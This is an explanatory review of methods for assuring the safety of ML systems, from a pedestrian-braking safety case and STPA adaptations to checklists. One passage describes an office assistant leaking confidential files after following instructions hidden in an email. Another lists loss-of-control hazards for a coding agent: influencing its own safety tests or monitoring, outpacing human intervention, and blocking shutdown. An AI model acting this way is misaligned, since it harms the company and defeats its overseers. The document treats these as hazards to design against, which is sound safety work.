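- *Completeness* means that the data cover the measurable range of conditions. For a vehicle that drives at all hours, Hawkins and colleagues suggest collecting images in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights and under street lamps.
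- *Accuracy* concerns the measurements and labels. If a pedestrian's position matters to within 50 centimetres, labellers need a rule for which part of the body to mark, such as the part nearest the road.
- *Balance* concerns how many examples there are of each kind. In the data behind a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were male.

A data set can be complete without being balanced. One with ten night-time images and a million daytime ones includes both conditions, but the model will learn little about the night. If the two are balanced, the model's average error rate on the data no longer equals its rate on the road, so a tester has to measure day and night separately and weight the results by how often the car drives in each.

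The labels also limit how strict a requirement can usefully be. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled medical images. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the researchers used labels the specialists had settled by discussion instead of by majority vote. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe another experiment in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81% of their own earlier labels. Pedestrians are presumably easier to label than web pages, but if 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a tester cannot establish a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 without checking the disputed images by hand.

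AMLAS also requires three separate data sets. Developers train the model on the first and test their progress on the second. They use the third only for final verification, and it must not influence training.

### A complete example: SMIRK

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that Swedish companies and researchers built for a driving simulator. Its safety case appeared in 2022, before ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle document on AI safety. The developers published the code, the data and every document that AMLAS requires. They believe they were the first people other than the method's inventors to apply it in full.

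A radar detects an object ahead and calculates how long the car has before hitting it. If that time is below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small, widely used object detector that the team trained to find pedestrians. If the model finds one, a second network checks whether the input resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

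The team deliberately chose a very easy operating domain, a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

#### Hazards and requirements

The team identified two hazards in a hazard analysis workshop. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may well die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, the outcome can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

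The system requirement that SMIRK must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent covers both hazards. The team split it into two requirements. The first, from the "if", is to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision. The second, from the "only if", is to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. False detections that do resemble the training data are covered by a separate limit on false detections per image.

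The team adapted the numbers from earlier work on pedestrian detection. They took the 93% threshold directly from the AMLAS example and checked in the simulator that it worked for SMIRK. They took the four-second limit from an older braking system and confirmed it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. After a formal inspection, the team added two requirements that the first draft had missed, on the size of pedestrians in the image and on their appearance.

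#### Data

The team wrote twenty data requirements under the four AMLAS headings. They replaced the word "sufficient" in the requirements they borrowed. For example, one of their requirements specifies pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres.

The simulator had eight human figures, each of which performed 616 different walks and runs. Five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, represented objects that should not trigger the brake. The developers trained the model on only three of the figures and one shape, a cylinder. For the final verification they held back a woman in business clothes, a child, a road worker, a cube and a pyramid. This is a stricter test than dividing images of all the figures at random between training and testing, because the model was not trained on any images of these people. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model ran the verification.

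#### Results

The verification data contain 208,884 images. The results below compare the pedestrian model alone with the model plus the detector for unfamiliar inputs:

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
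| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also met its other two numerical limits. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres against a limit of 50, and the slowest image in the system tests took about 52 milliseconds to process against a limit of 100.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports that SMIRK met all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the fourth row. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain more. The testers allowed 3%, and the complete system's 2.3% meets only that looser limit.

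The first row is less informative than it looks because the testers divided the correct detections by all the images, including those with no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96.3%.

The fourth row is also evidence that the model's misses are not independent. On its own, the model missed about 0.14% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, two or more would fall within the same five images about 0.002% of the time. The observed figure is 0.13%, roughly seventy times higher.

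#### The detector for unfamiliar inputs

Without the extra detector, SMIRK would have exceeded the limit on false detections. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly, so SMIRK rejects an object when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. The team first gave the detector the whole camera image, but the background affected the result more than the object did, so they switched to the contents of the bounding box. They turned the detector off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable. SMIRK permanently ignores any object it has rejected.

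Within 80 metres, the detector cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The team accepted this trade-off, which may be reasonable because the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract ghost braking.

The published counts show that about 92% of the extra misses involved the male figure, who is the road worker in the verification data, and that all of the extra misses were within 50 metres. They imply that SMIRK missed him in about 8% of the images at that range, which is above the 7% limit. The average across the three figures is still 3.2% because SMIRK rarely missed the woman or the child at that range. The detector worked as the team intended, since the worker looks different from the three figures in the training data. But SMIRK must also identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and here that requirement conflicts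 with the one to reject unfamiliar input.

Some of the false detections were not dangerous. The testers counted a box as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Most of the remaining false detections were poorly fitting boxes around children far from the car, so braking would have been right.

#### Tests of the whole system

The team then ran the complete braking system in the simulator. They reduced 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and angle to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values, and added 13 scenarios with basic shapes. SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios, in the first image after the time to collision fell below four seconds, and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with shapes.

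In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away runs towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hits them at almost that speed. SMIRK still passes because it is only required to start braking, not to avoid the collision. A better model would not have helped, because this one detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity.

#### What the team does not claim

The team stresses that SMIRK should not be used in a real vehicle. The safety case covers the ML component only within its narrow domain, and the team has not systematically analysed how much of it would carry over to a real car. The simulated scenery hardly changes apart from the clouds, so the model saw very few examples of things that are not pedestrians. All the basic shapes share one simplistic radar signature. The safety case also excludes deliberate attacks. Even for this minimal system, the team found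 the documentation large.

They also report that their industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project had to remove most of the record of who contributed what. Similar worries may explain why so few complete safety cases are public.

Work on the method has continued since 2022. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) presented it in a reliability engineering journal. Hawkins, Paterson and other colleagues at York also addressed how to calculate a threshold instead of borrowing one, a question SMIRK had left open.

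### Calculating a threshold from the hazard

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempt this for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A trained model finds the lane markings, and ordinary software uses them to estimate where the car is. The requirements become more specific in four steps:

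1. The car must stay within a safe area of the road, with a probability of failure below 1 in 100 million per hour.
2. The estimated position in the lane must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row. This part of the system receives about half of the permitted risk.
3. The ML component has limits on position errors, false markings, missed markings and how long errors may last.
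4. The model must have an accuracy of at least 0.889. It must find more than 91% of the real markings, and more than 99.5% of the markings it reports must be real.

This is better than an accuracy figure alone because the second and third steps limit errors that persist. The group also proposes a sentence template for component requirements, with slots for the context, the metric, the threshold, the number of images, the probability of failure and the confidence in it.

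The calculation behind the accuracy figure is less convincing. The group assumes that errors make further errors 1.05 times as likely, and calculates that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of images, an accuracy of 0.973. They then settle on 0.889 after weighing this result against other protections in the system and test results, without quantifying either. That allows errors in 11.1% of images, about four times as many as the calculation permits.

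The group leaves the full derivation to later work. Their result matches the product of 143 error probabilities, starting at 0.027, with each 5% higher than the last. If that is the method, the "probabilities" exceed 1 after about 75 images, so the 0.973 would need a better justification too.

The limit on position error is also flawed. The group requires a mean squared error below 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. A value of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is more than the car can tolerate. A limit on the average also allows some errors to be much larger. A reviewer can find these problems because the group published its steps, but has no steps to check for the borrowed value of 0.93.

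For robustness, Shahbeigi and colleagues attach the performance limits to specific parts of the operating domain. Engineers might start with a sunny highway, add the same highway in rain, and continue until the parts cover every condition that affects the model. They can leave out conditions that make no difference, such as air temperature, but must record the omission. A requirement like "performs as required in all lighting" can then be tested, although someone still has to judge which conditions matter.

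### Gaps in the methods

The survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins appeared a few months before the lane study and explains why that study was attempted. The survey concludes that AMLAS specifies what developers must demonstrate but gives no detailed methods for writing ML safety requirements, judging whether they are good enough or tracing them to the hazards. Hawkins is also the first author of AMLAS, so this is partly a criticism of his own work.

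Some of the gaps concern definitions. Nobody can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian, and the survey favours partial specifications that state what developers do know about the concept. Robustness has no agreed formal definition either. Researchers tend to study one aspect of it, such as resistance to image noise or deliberate attacks, without considering where the system will operate. One proposal is that a model should recognise an object in a distorted image if a human driver still can. Testers can measure this, but the standard would allow a model to miss a pedestrian in fog if a human driver would too.

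A requirement that uses a word such as "complete" to describe data can be checked only against some reference. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that provides such a reference. In it, Barzamini and Rahimi collect the concepts that matter in a field and check how many appear in the data set. The usual performance measures do not show safety directly, so Herd and Burton propose more cautious versions that take into account the number of test samples, how well the model's confidence scores match its real error rate, and how much of the domain the data cover.

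Traceability is the least developed area. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete solutions. They suggest adding a satisfaction argument to each link, a written reason why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. For SMIRK's 93%, such an argument would have to connect the share of pedestrians identified in single images to the chance of hitting someone. Developers would need to review the argument whenever they retrain the model, since new training data can change which pedestrians it misses even when overall accuracy stays the same.

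## How is the method adapted to reinforcement learning, generative models and social harm?

STPA suits an emergency brake well because the controller sends a command that engineers can name, and everyone agrees that hitting a pedestrian is a loss. Researchers have since applied it to systems that lack one or both of these features. For example, a neural network flying a drone never issues a distinct command to avoid a tree. Losses from an image generator are harder to agree on, because it is unlikely to injure anyone but may be useless to artists whose words it does not recognise.

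### A learned policy with no separate commands

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, acts, receives a reward, and repeats this millions of times. Training searches for a policy, meaning a rule for turning observations into actions, that collects as much reward as possible in the long run:

total reward = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

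Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a crash 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. In the standard setup, the designers can discourage crashes only by including a negative reward for them in this sum.

An analyst can examine the navigation, obstacle avoidance and motor control of a conventional drone separately. A learned policy does all three in one network, and checking every combination of observation and action is impossible. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, therefore divide the mission instead of the controller. Their steps compare with the standard ones as follows:

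| Standard STPA | RL-STPA |
|---|---|
| Define losses and hazards | Unchanged |
| Draw the control structure | Divide the mission into subtasks by phase, by expert judgement, or by grouping situations in which the network's internal activity is similar |
| Find unsafe control actions | Train the policy on the whole mission, test it on each subtask, and apply the usual four categories to whole behaviours such as avoiding an obstacle |
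| Reason about the control loop to find loss scenarios | Disturb the simulation and study the flights that go wrong |
| Write requirements | Limit the operating domain, or change the rewards and the training, then repeat from the second step |

The group trains the policy on the whole mission because some useful behaviours serve several aims at once and might not develop if each phase were trained separately. Testers can still isolate one phase and score it with its own measure.

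The fourth row departs most from the standard method. The engineers vary the conditions and see when the drone hits a tree, rather than imagining why it might. They propose adding wind of up to 40 miles per hour, blocking up to half the field of view, and delaying the sensor data by up to five frames, among other disturbances. This can reveal weaknesses that nobody would have predicted from a diagram, but only for disturbances on the list, which doesn't include a payload that shifts in flight.

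#### The drone in the wind

The example is a simulated quadcopter that delivers a package in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and leave the package within half a metre of the target. The group lists three hazards: coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. They divide the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. After 20 million training steps, they tested the policy on the second subtask, in which the drone starts on one side of a tree and has to reach the other. The success rates, from 20 flights per condition, were:

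| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of flights. The group attributes most failures to one unsafe control action, in which the agent doesn't apply obstacle avoidance strongly enough. This explains little, because a drone that hits a tree has by definition not avoided it strongly enough. The group can link conditions to failures statistically but acknowledges that it has only a limited understanding of why the network acts as it does.

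The resulting requirement limits the operating domain. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles that do not vary in size. Their results don't support this, because one of the 20 flights at 4.5 m/s failed, and with so few flights the true failure rate could be as high as about 22% (at 95% confidence). Even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

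The drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree in the easiest condition, a single tree in still air. This is the first hazard on the group's list, but the flights counted as successes because the drone didn't crash. The group had defined a penalty for coming too close, −5 × (*m* − *d*)/*m*, where *m* is the minimum separation and *d* is the distance to the obstacle. The penalty is −2.5 at half the minimum separation and −5 on contact, but the results table gives only success rates.

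The wind limit needs a controller to enforce it. The drone has a laser scanner, a GPS receiver and motion sensors, none of which measures wind directly, so someone must check the wind before launch and decide what happens if it rises during the flight. An analyst drawing a control structure diagram would probably notice that nobody has this job. RL-STPA replaces the diagram with a list of mission phases, so it loses this way of finding the gap. It would be better to keep both the list and the diagram, and to show the operator as well as the agent in the diagram.

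To make the drone more robust, the group added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results to future work, so there is no evidence yet that using the analysis to change the training makes this drone safer.

### A risk score with the wrong target

Every US state runs a programme that monitors prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids. In many states, software trained on patient data also gives each patient a risk score, which doctors and pharmacists must check before they prescribe or dispense. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) counted 27 programmes with such scores among the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The group, from the Naval Postgraduate School, had no access to a real scoring system or its data, so it reconstructed one from user manuals, pharmacy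 procedures, legal documents and published research.

They changed the method in two ways. First, they replaced the last of the four standard ways a command can be unsafe. That category, stopping a command too soon or applying it too long, makes little sense for a score, so they substituted giving a command to an excessive or insufficient degree. This gives the handbook's check for settings that are too high or too low its own columns in the table. A score that is too low can lead a doctor to over-prescribe, while one that is too high can lead to untreated pain, a doctor who drops the patient, or a patient who gives up on the medical system.

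The second change was to treat the development team as a controller. Its commands are decisions, such as which data to use and which objective function (the quantity a model is trained to maximise or minimise) to set. The same analysis then covers both the pharmacist's decision and a mistake the development team made years before the patient entered the pharmacy.

The main finding of Jatho and colleagues is that the score's objective function is to reduce drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs, although the programmes are meant to reduce addiction and overdose deaths. Reducing diversion helps only if it leads to fewer deaths, and the analysis shows how it could lead to more. A patient with a high score may be refused treatment and turn to illegal drugs, with no doctor or pharmacist to prevent an overdose. Doctors may refuse such patients to protect their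 own ratings, which depend on the scores of all their patients.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The group had to infer the score's target, and the state manuals it quotes describe key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death", which sounds closer to the official aim. Nationally, diversion and opioid prescribing fell as the programmes spread, while overdose deaths rose. Other changes, including the spread of illegally made fentanyl, could explain this.

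Earlier researchers had identified the mismatch. Jatho and colleagues argue that this took substantial research, whereas they found it in the first steps of STPA. But they drew on research about these same scores, so they may well have known what to look for. A fairer test would give the system description to a team that had never heard of the problem.

The group also cites work by the economist Angela Kilby on how often such scores are wrong. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true positives, and they made up 37% of all the patients the score should have found. In a population of 100,000, the top 1% would include 110 true positives and 890 false positives, and the score would miss about 190 others who needed help.

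Turning these findings into requirements takes more work than the group suggests. Its table links the choice of objective function to every hazard except a leaked score, but doesn't specify which choices lead to which hazard. Inverting such an entry produces only a requirement to avoid bad choices. A more usable requirement might be for the developer to show, before release and every year afterwards, that overdose deaths do not rise among patients whose treatment changed because of the score. A health authority with access to patient records could check this, but the group could not.

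In a second case, on police use of facial recognition, the same method produced 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. One such action is that developers do not define measures of success that account for social effects. The group calculates that a system with 99.9% accuracy, used once on each of New York City's 5.4 million adults, would misidentify about 5,400 of them. A requirement for this system should therefore limit the number of wrong matches at the scale of actual use.

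### Filters, artists and late requirements

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, deliberately left the steps unchanged to find out whether STPA and the older FMEA would reveal social and ethical risks in text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written description. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models, and carried out each analysis in 10 to 12 hours.

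Only the losses were unusual. The group based them on what artists and developers valued, and listed the loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They then analysed three parts of the process separately:

- Preparing the training data, with 22 unsafe control actions.
- Combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures, with 16.
- A filmmaker using the finished product to plan a video for a client, with 9.

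The best example from the first part is a filter that developers use to remove non-English text from the training data. It may also remove English words that are new or used only by some social groups. Since new words often come from marginalised groups, artists from those groups may find that the model can't draw what they describe. Both FMEA and STPA led to this finding, but only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters.

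The two findings lead to different requirements. The first could require the filter to keep a set share of the words on a regularly updated list of new and regional English, which a developer could test in an afternoon. The second sets a deadline for a team, which a manager can check in the project records. Rismani and colleagues tested neither finding. They compared their findings with published research and argue that full validation is difficult because many of the predicted failures have not happened yet. That may be true of rare accidents, but a language filter is easy to test.

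They also note that all 22 unsafe control actions in the first part were linked to at least one hazard, and take this as a sign that the method captures how hazards are connected. But an unsafe control action is by definition one that leads to a hazard, so this result was guaranteed.

### A guideline for newcomers

Rismani next worked with Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon to turn this experience into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. Their paper *From Silos to Systems* (2024) develops it from three cases: a Dutch system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies; a Canadian reinforcement learning agent that sets insulin doses; and the use of image generators for storyboards.

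The standard steps needed few changes. The guideline mainly adds prompts to look for safety-critical losses, such as an infant's death; performance losses, such as wasted time; and sociotechnical losses, such as a breach of privacy. It also describes three common types of unsafe control action: malfunctions, such as an insulin pump not releasing enough insulin; poor design decisions or misuse of the system; and communication failures, such as a development team receiving the wrong safety requirements.

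In the sepsis system, the data team might make the poor design decision to include variables that reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis, such as an order for a particular blood test. The model would then look accurate in testing, but on the ward it would often warn doctors only about babies they were already worried about. The corresponding requirement is that the training data contain nothing that staff record because they already suspect sepsis. A developer can check this by comparing the time of each entry with the time of the first suspicion.

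Drawing the control structure for this system also means deciding whether the warning system controls the doctors. It does if the hospital requires them to act on its warnings, and a false alarm then becomes an unsafe command. If doctors may ignore a warning, it is feedback to them.

PHASE differs from RL-STPA in concentrating on the people and processes around a trained model. Rismani and colleagues observe that developers control a network's data and design but not what it learns, which limits how far an analyst can draw a system boundary around the model itself. For the insulin agent, this focus leaves a gap in the analysis of the model that disturbance tests could fill, for example by simulating a patient who skips a meal.

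The evidence for PHASE is limited. Its developers checked their results against the literature and with experts. Four people also tried an early draft, and the group then improved its wording. None of this shows whether a newcomer using the guideline will find the hazards that matter.

### Language models that use tools

A language model working as an agent calls tools, such as a function that sends an email or deletes a file. This makes it easier to analyse than the drone in one respect, because each tool call is a separate command that other software can inspect and block before it runs.

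An AI office assistant that can read company files and send email might take the unsafe control action of emailing confidential data to someone outside the company. In one possible loss scenario, the model follows instructions hidden in a stranger's email. Telling the model not to do this is a weak safeguard, because the model may not comply. A stronger requirement is that once the assistant has opened a confidential file, the software that executes its tool calls must block email to outside addresses until an employee approves it. An engineer can test this rule without working out why the model is sending an email, but the rule also blocks harmless messages, such as a lunch invitation to a client.

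*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) draws on the STPA handbook and on research into access control and rules that software enforces while an agent is running. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. The controllers include the model, a layer that validates its output, a gate that releases finished reports, and an on-call engineer. The paper's findings include unlogged model calls, a system description altered to steer the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

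From these the project derived 21 principles for the analyses the tool writes and 8 for the system around it, and linked each one to the specific code that enforces it. For example, the gate would have to refuse any report with unresolved errors, and a tester could check this by submitting one. This improves on requirements that exist only in a document. Such a test shows that the code enforces the rule, but not that the 29 principles cover the most important dangers, such as a plausible report that omits a hazard.

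### A company that uses its own coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply the method to general-purpose models. They consider an advanced AI developer that lets a model write and run code on the developer's internal systems. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the model's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

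The developer is a generic one, reconstructed from public documents. The group lists six losses, including the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. It then identifies eight hazards and inverts each one to get a requirement:

| Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The AI system has more permissions than its task needs | Restrict permissions to the minimum for the current task |
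| The company uses the system's output without effective independent checks | Verify the output before it enters the company's code or infrastructure |
| Only automated tools filter the monitoring data before a person sees them | Give people access to data that automated tools have not filtered |
| Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | Keep safeguards at or above the level of those capabilities at all times |
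| The task exceeds what the company has validated the system for | Define the validated range and enforce it |
| The system acts faster than the company can detect and intervene | Make detection and intervention faster than any safety-relevant action |
| The system influences its own safety tests, monitoring tools or training data | Develop and maintain these independently of the system |
| The company's setup prevents a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state | Avoid dependencies that block either one |

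Each hazard also has two fallback requirements. The company must detect when the safeguards are too weak for the model, and then either strengthen them or restrict what the model may do. If losses have occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the damage, and validate the safeguards before restarting it.

The group had to adapt STPA very little, probably because the controllers in its analysis are mostly people and teams with clear commands. But the requirements are at an early stage. An engineer could test the first requirement by comparing the system's permissions with a list of what the task needs. The fourth requirement depends on "actual capabilities", which a company knows only through tests that may underestimate them. It would be easier to enforce a rule that no new model gets internal access until the company has tested the safeguards against that model.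 Carlucci and colleagues point out elsewhere in the study that an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring still has its old settings.

The sixth requirement needs a number. In public documents that give a figure, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds would run 180 commands in 30 minutes. The company would have to decide which of those commands could cause irreversible harm, and delay or block them until someone has checked them.

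The group acknowledges that nobody has tested whether these hazards occur at a real company, and that different analysts could reasonably produce a different list. It does not rank the hazards because the necessary data are not public.

### How wide should the analysis be?

Researchers disagree about which losses the hazard analysis should include. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon want to include every kind of harm. They argue that STPA developed around technologies such as aircraft, where people agree on what is unsafe, and that no such agreement exists for AI. Listing the losses at the start at least makes the people involved discuss them. Carlucci and colleagues limit the analysis to losses for the developer's own organisation. They accept that the stakes for society are higher, but think that combining organisational and societal losses would make the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements.

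In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) draw a very wide boundary around their example, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from the language model GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, from hikers to local businesses, and 145 losses. They then derived 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and merged similar ones with the model's help to leave 50. The model also suggested 10 to 15 possible controls per hazard, so covering all 50 would produce at least 500 suggestions for someone to read. Hong and colleagues support wide analyses but acknowledge that theirs quickly became unmanageable. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not test whether the resulting design was safer.

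An analysis with a narrow boundary can also produce a long list. Carlucci's group used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios for the single company it analyzed, then merged them into roughly 30.

Much of the trouble comes from using the word "hazard" loosely. A hazard should be a dangerous state of the whole system, not a cause inside one part. One entry on the trail list, that the system recommends trails in dangerous conditions, fits this definition. Another, that the system has no central dashboard for monitoring its performance, is a missing control and belongs in the fourth step as a cause. A third, that the system does not personalise its recommendations, only restates the loss "lack of personalization". PHASE has a similar problem when it lists a model that is "not interpretable" as a hazard of the sepsis system. The dangerous state is that a doctor acts on a false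 alarm or dismisses a real one, and an unclear model is one possible cause.

Vague losses also weaken the links that are supposed to make the analysis traceable. The text-to-image study and the loss-of-control study both list damage to reputation as a loss and link it to all 17 of their hazards. Almost any accident damages the reputation of the company responsible, so the link doesn't help an engineer decide which hazard to deal with first.

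Social harm still belongs in the analysis, because the definition of a loss already covers it, and without the wider losses nobody would have looked for the filter that removes new words. A drawback of the narrow boundary is that the six losses in the coding-agent study include revenue and reputation but not injury to anyone outside the company. Carlucci and colleagues leave that to a society-level analysis but don't say who should carry it out.

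A better compromise is to keep the range of losses broad and apply the definition of a hazard strictly. Jatho and colleagues partly did this by grouping more than 30 losses into five, which still included untreated pain and patients pushed towards illegal drugs. A team also needs a rule for what to tackle first, because it is easy to start a long list with the comfortable items. Hong and colleagues worked out controls for three of their 50 hazards (poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent), but not for the chatbot sending hikers out in dangerous conditions.

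## What kinds of safety checklist are used, and what does each catch?

Even a long hazard analysis can omit an accident that later happens. Reviewers use checklists to look for such gaps, because a written question can remind them of something the analyst never considered. Checklists differ mainly in what the reviewer examines: the written requirements, how the team trained the model, the assurance tasks due at a given level of risk, or the finished argument that the product is safe enough.

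### Questions about the requirements

In 1991, Jaffe, Leveson, Heimdahl and Melhart drew up formal criteria for judging whether the requirements for a control program are complete. Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at Iowa State University and JPL, later translated them into plain English. The result, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues' *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, has 16 questions, including these two:

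- "Is the software's response to out-of-range values specified for every input?"
- "If input arrives when it shouldn't, is a response specified?"

Other questions cover missing inputs, overload, and whether every path out of a hazardous state leads to a low-risk one. Another is whether the specification gives the earliest time at which the software will accept an input and the latest time at which the data still count as valid. This question applies directly to the Mars Polar Lander, whose touchdown signal needed both limits. A reviewer who put it to the programmers would have had to look for a specific altitude or time, not just a general instruction to ignore false signals.

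Lutz used the questions to target errors that engineers had found late in spacecraft development. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993), she examined 87 safety-related software errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, all found during integration and system testing. When she compared the checklist with the causes of such errors, it addressed some but not all of them. Because she made this comparison after the errors were known, it shows that the list contained relevant questions, but not that a reviewer who asked them early enough would have noticed the errors.

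A later trial is more informative. In 1998, Lutz, Helmer and colleagues, in *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, applied a longer version with 46 items to software for cockpit displays. They used 28 items on one part of the display and five on another, more complicated part. Together with the modelling that the checklist required, this raised 34 issues:

| Outcome | Issues |
|---|---|
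| The project updated its requirements or specifications | 11 |
| The question was still open, and went to the developers for a decision | 9 |
| Other requirements or design details already contained the answer | 8 |
| The analyst had made a mistake or misunderstood something | 6 |

Between 11 and 20 of the issues were therefore real gaps, depending on how many of the open ones were. One open issue was that nobody had written down whether an icon should reappear once an error flag clears. The trial had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these gaps an experienced reviewer would have found without the checklist.

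The group then used an FMEA and fault trees to look for hazards, and found nine possible hazardous situations, including an autopilot that is engaged while the display shows that it isn't. This analysis also led to requirements to ignore brief faults, which is the kind of rule the lander needed. Checklist questions helped the group find missing responses, but the group needed a hazard analysis to find out which wrong displays could endanger an aircraft.

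More recent data suggest that missing responses are still common. NASA (2023) compiled 55 serious software incidents in aerospace and attributed 40% of the errors to absent code, a category that includes missing requirements and situations nobody anticipated. It also found that software is much more likely to produce wrong output than to go silent. A timeout detects only silence, so a specification with a timeout for every input would still miss the more common problem of wrong output.

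### Which questions still work for a trained model?

The 16 questions assume that people wrote the program's logic. Some work just as well for a trained pedestrian detector, while others need rewriting or lose their point:

| Question for ordinary software | The same question for a trained detector |
|---|---|
| What does the software do with an out-of-range input? | Needs rewriting. Every pixel in a foggy image is within its normal range, so a reviewer has to ask whether the image resembles the training data. |
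| How long does the software wait for a missing input, and what does it do then? | Still works. A camera can freeze whatever software reads its images. |
| When are data too old to use? | Still works. A correct box from two seconds ago may now be in the wrong place. |
| Does the same input always lead to the same path through the code? | Loses most of its point. A typical network performs the same operations on every image, yet a small change to the image can change the result. |
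| Does the software use all the data from the sensors? | Misleading. The network receives every pixel but may base its answer on the background. |
| Can the program reach every part of its code? | Loses its point. Almost any image passes through the whole network. |
| Does every path from a hazardous state lead to a low-risk state? | Still works, but for the whole car rather than the model. |

The questions that still apply mostly concern the connections between the model and the rest of the system. The same is true of the items NASA requires for safety-critical software. For example, the software must check certain prerequisites before it carries out a safety-critical command. Engineers can write and test this check in ordinary code, even if the command comes from a neural network.

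### Questions about the training process

If a detector misses people at night, the reason may lie in the images the team collected or in how it tested the model. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *The ML FMEA*, offer a template for finding such problems. They adapt process FMEA, which carmakers use mostly in manufacturing, to eleven steps in developing a model, from requesting data to studying feedback after release. For each step they list possible failures and countermeasures. Here is one row in shortened form:

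| Step | Failure | Effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the model | The test data are not independent of the training data | The model seems more reliable than it is | Collect and prepare a separate data set for validation |

Developers can easily cause this failure by accident. If they split a video at random, neighbouring frames end up in both the training and test sets, and the model is tested on scenes almost identical to those it was trained on.

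The team decides which failures to tackle first by rating each one for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the ratings. On the usual scale of 1 to 10, a failure that could kill someone but is rare and fairly easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. A failure that only delays the project might score 3 × 7 × 4 = 84, so the team would tackle it first. The team therefore needs a separate rule for the most severe failures.

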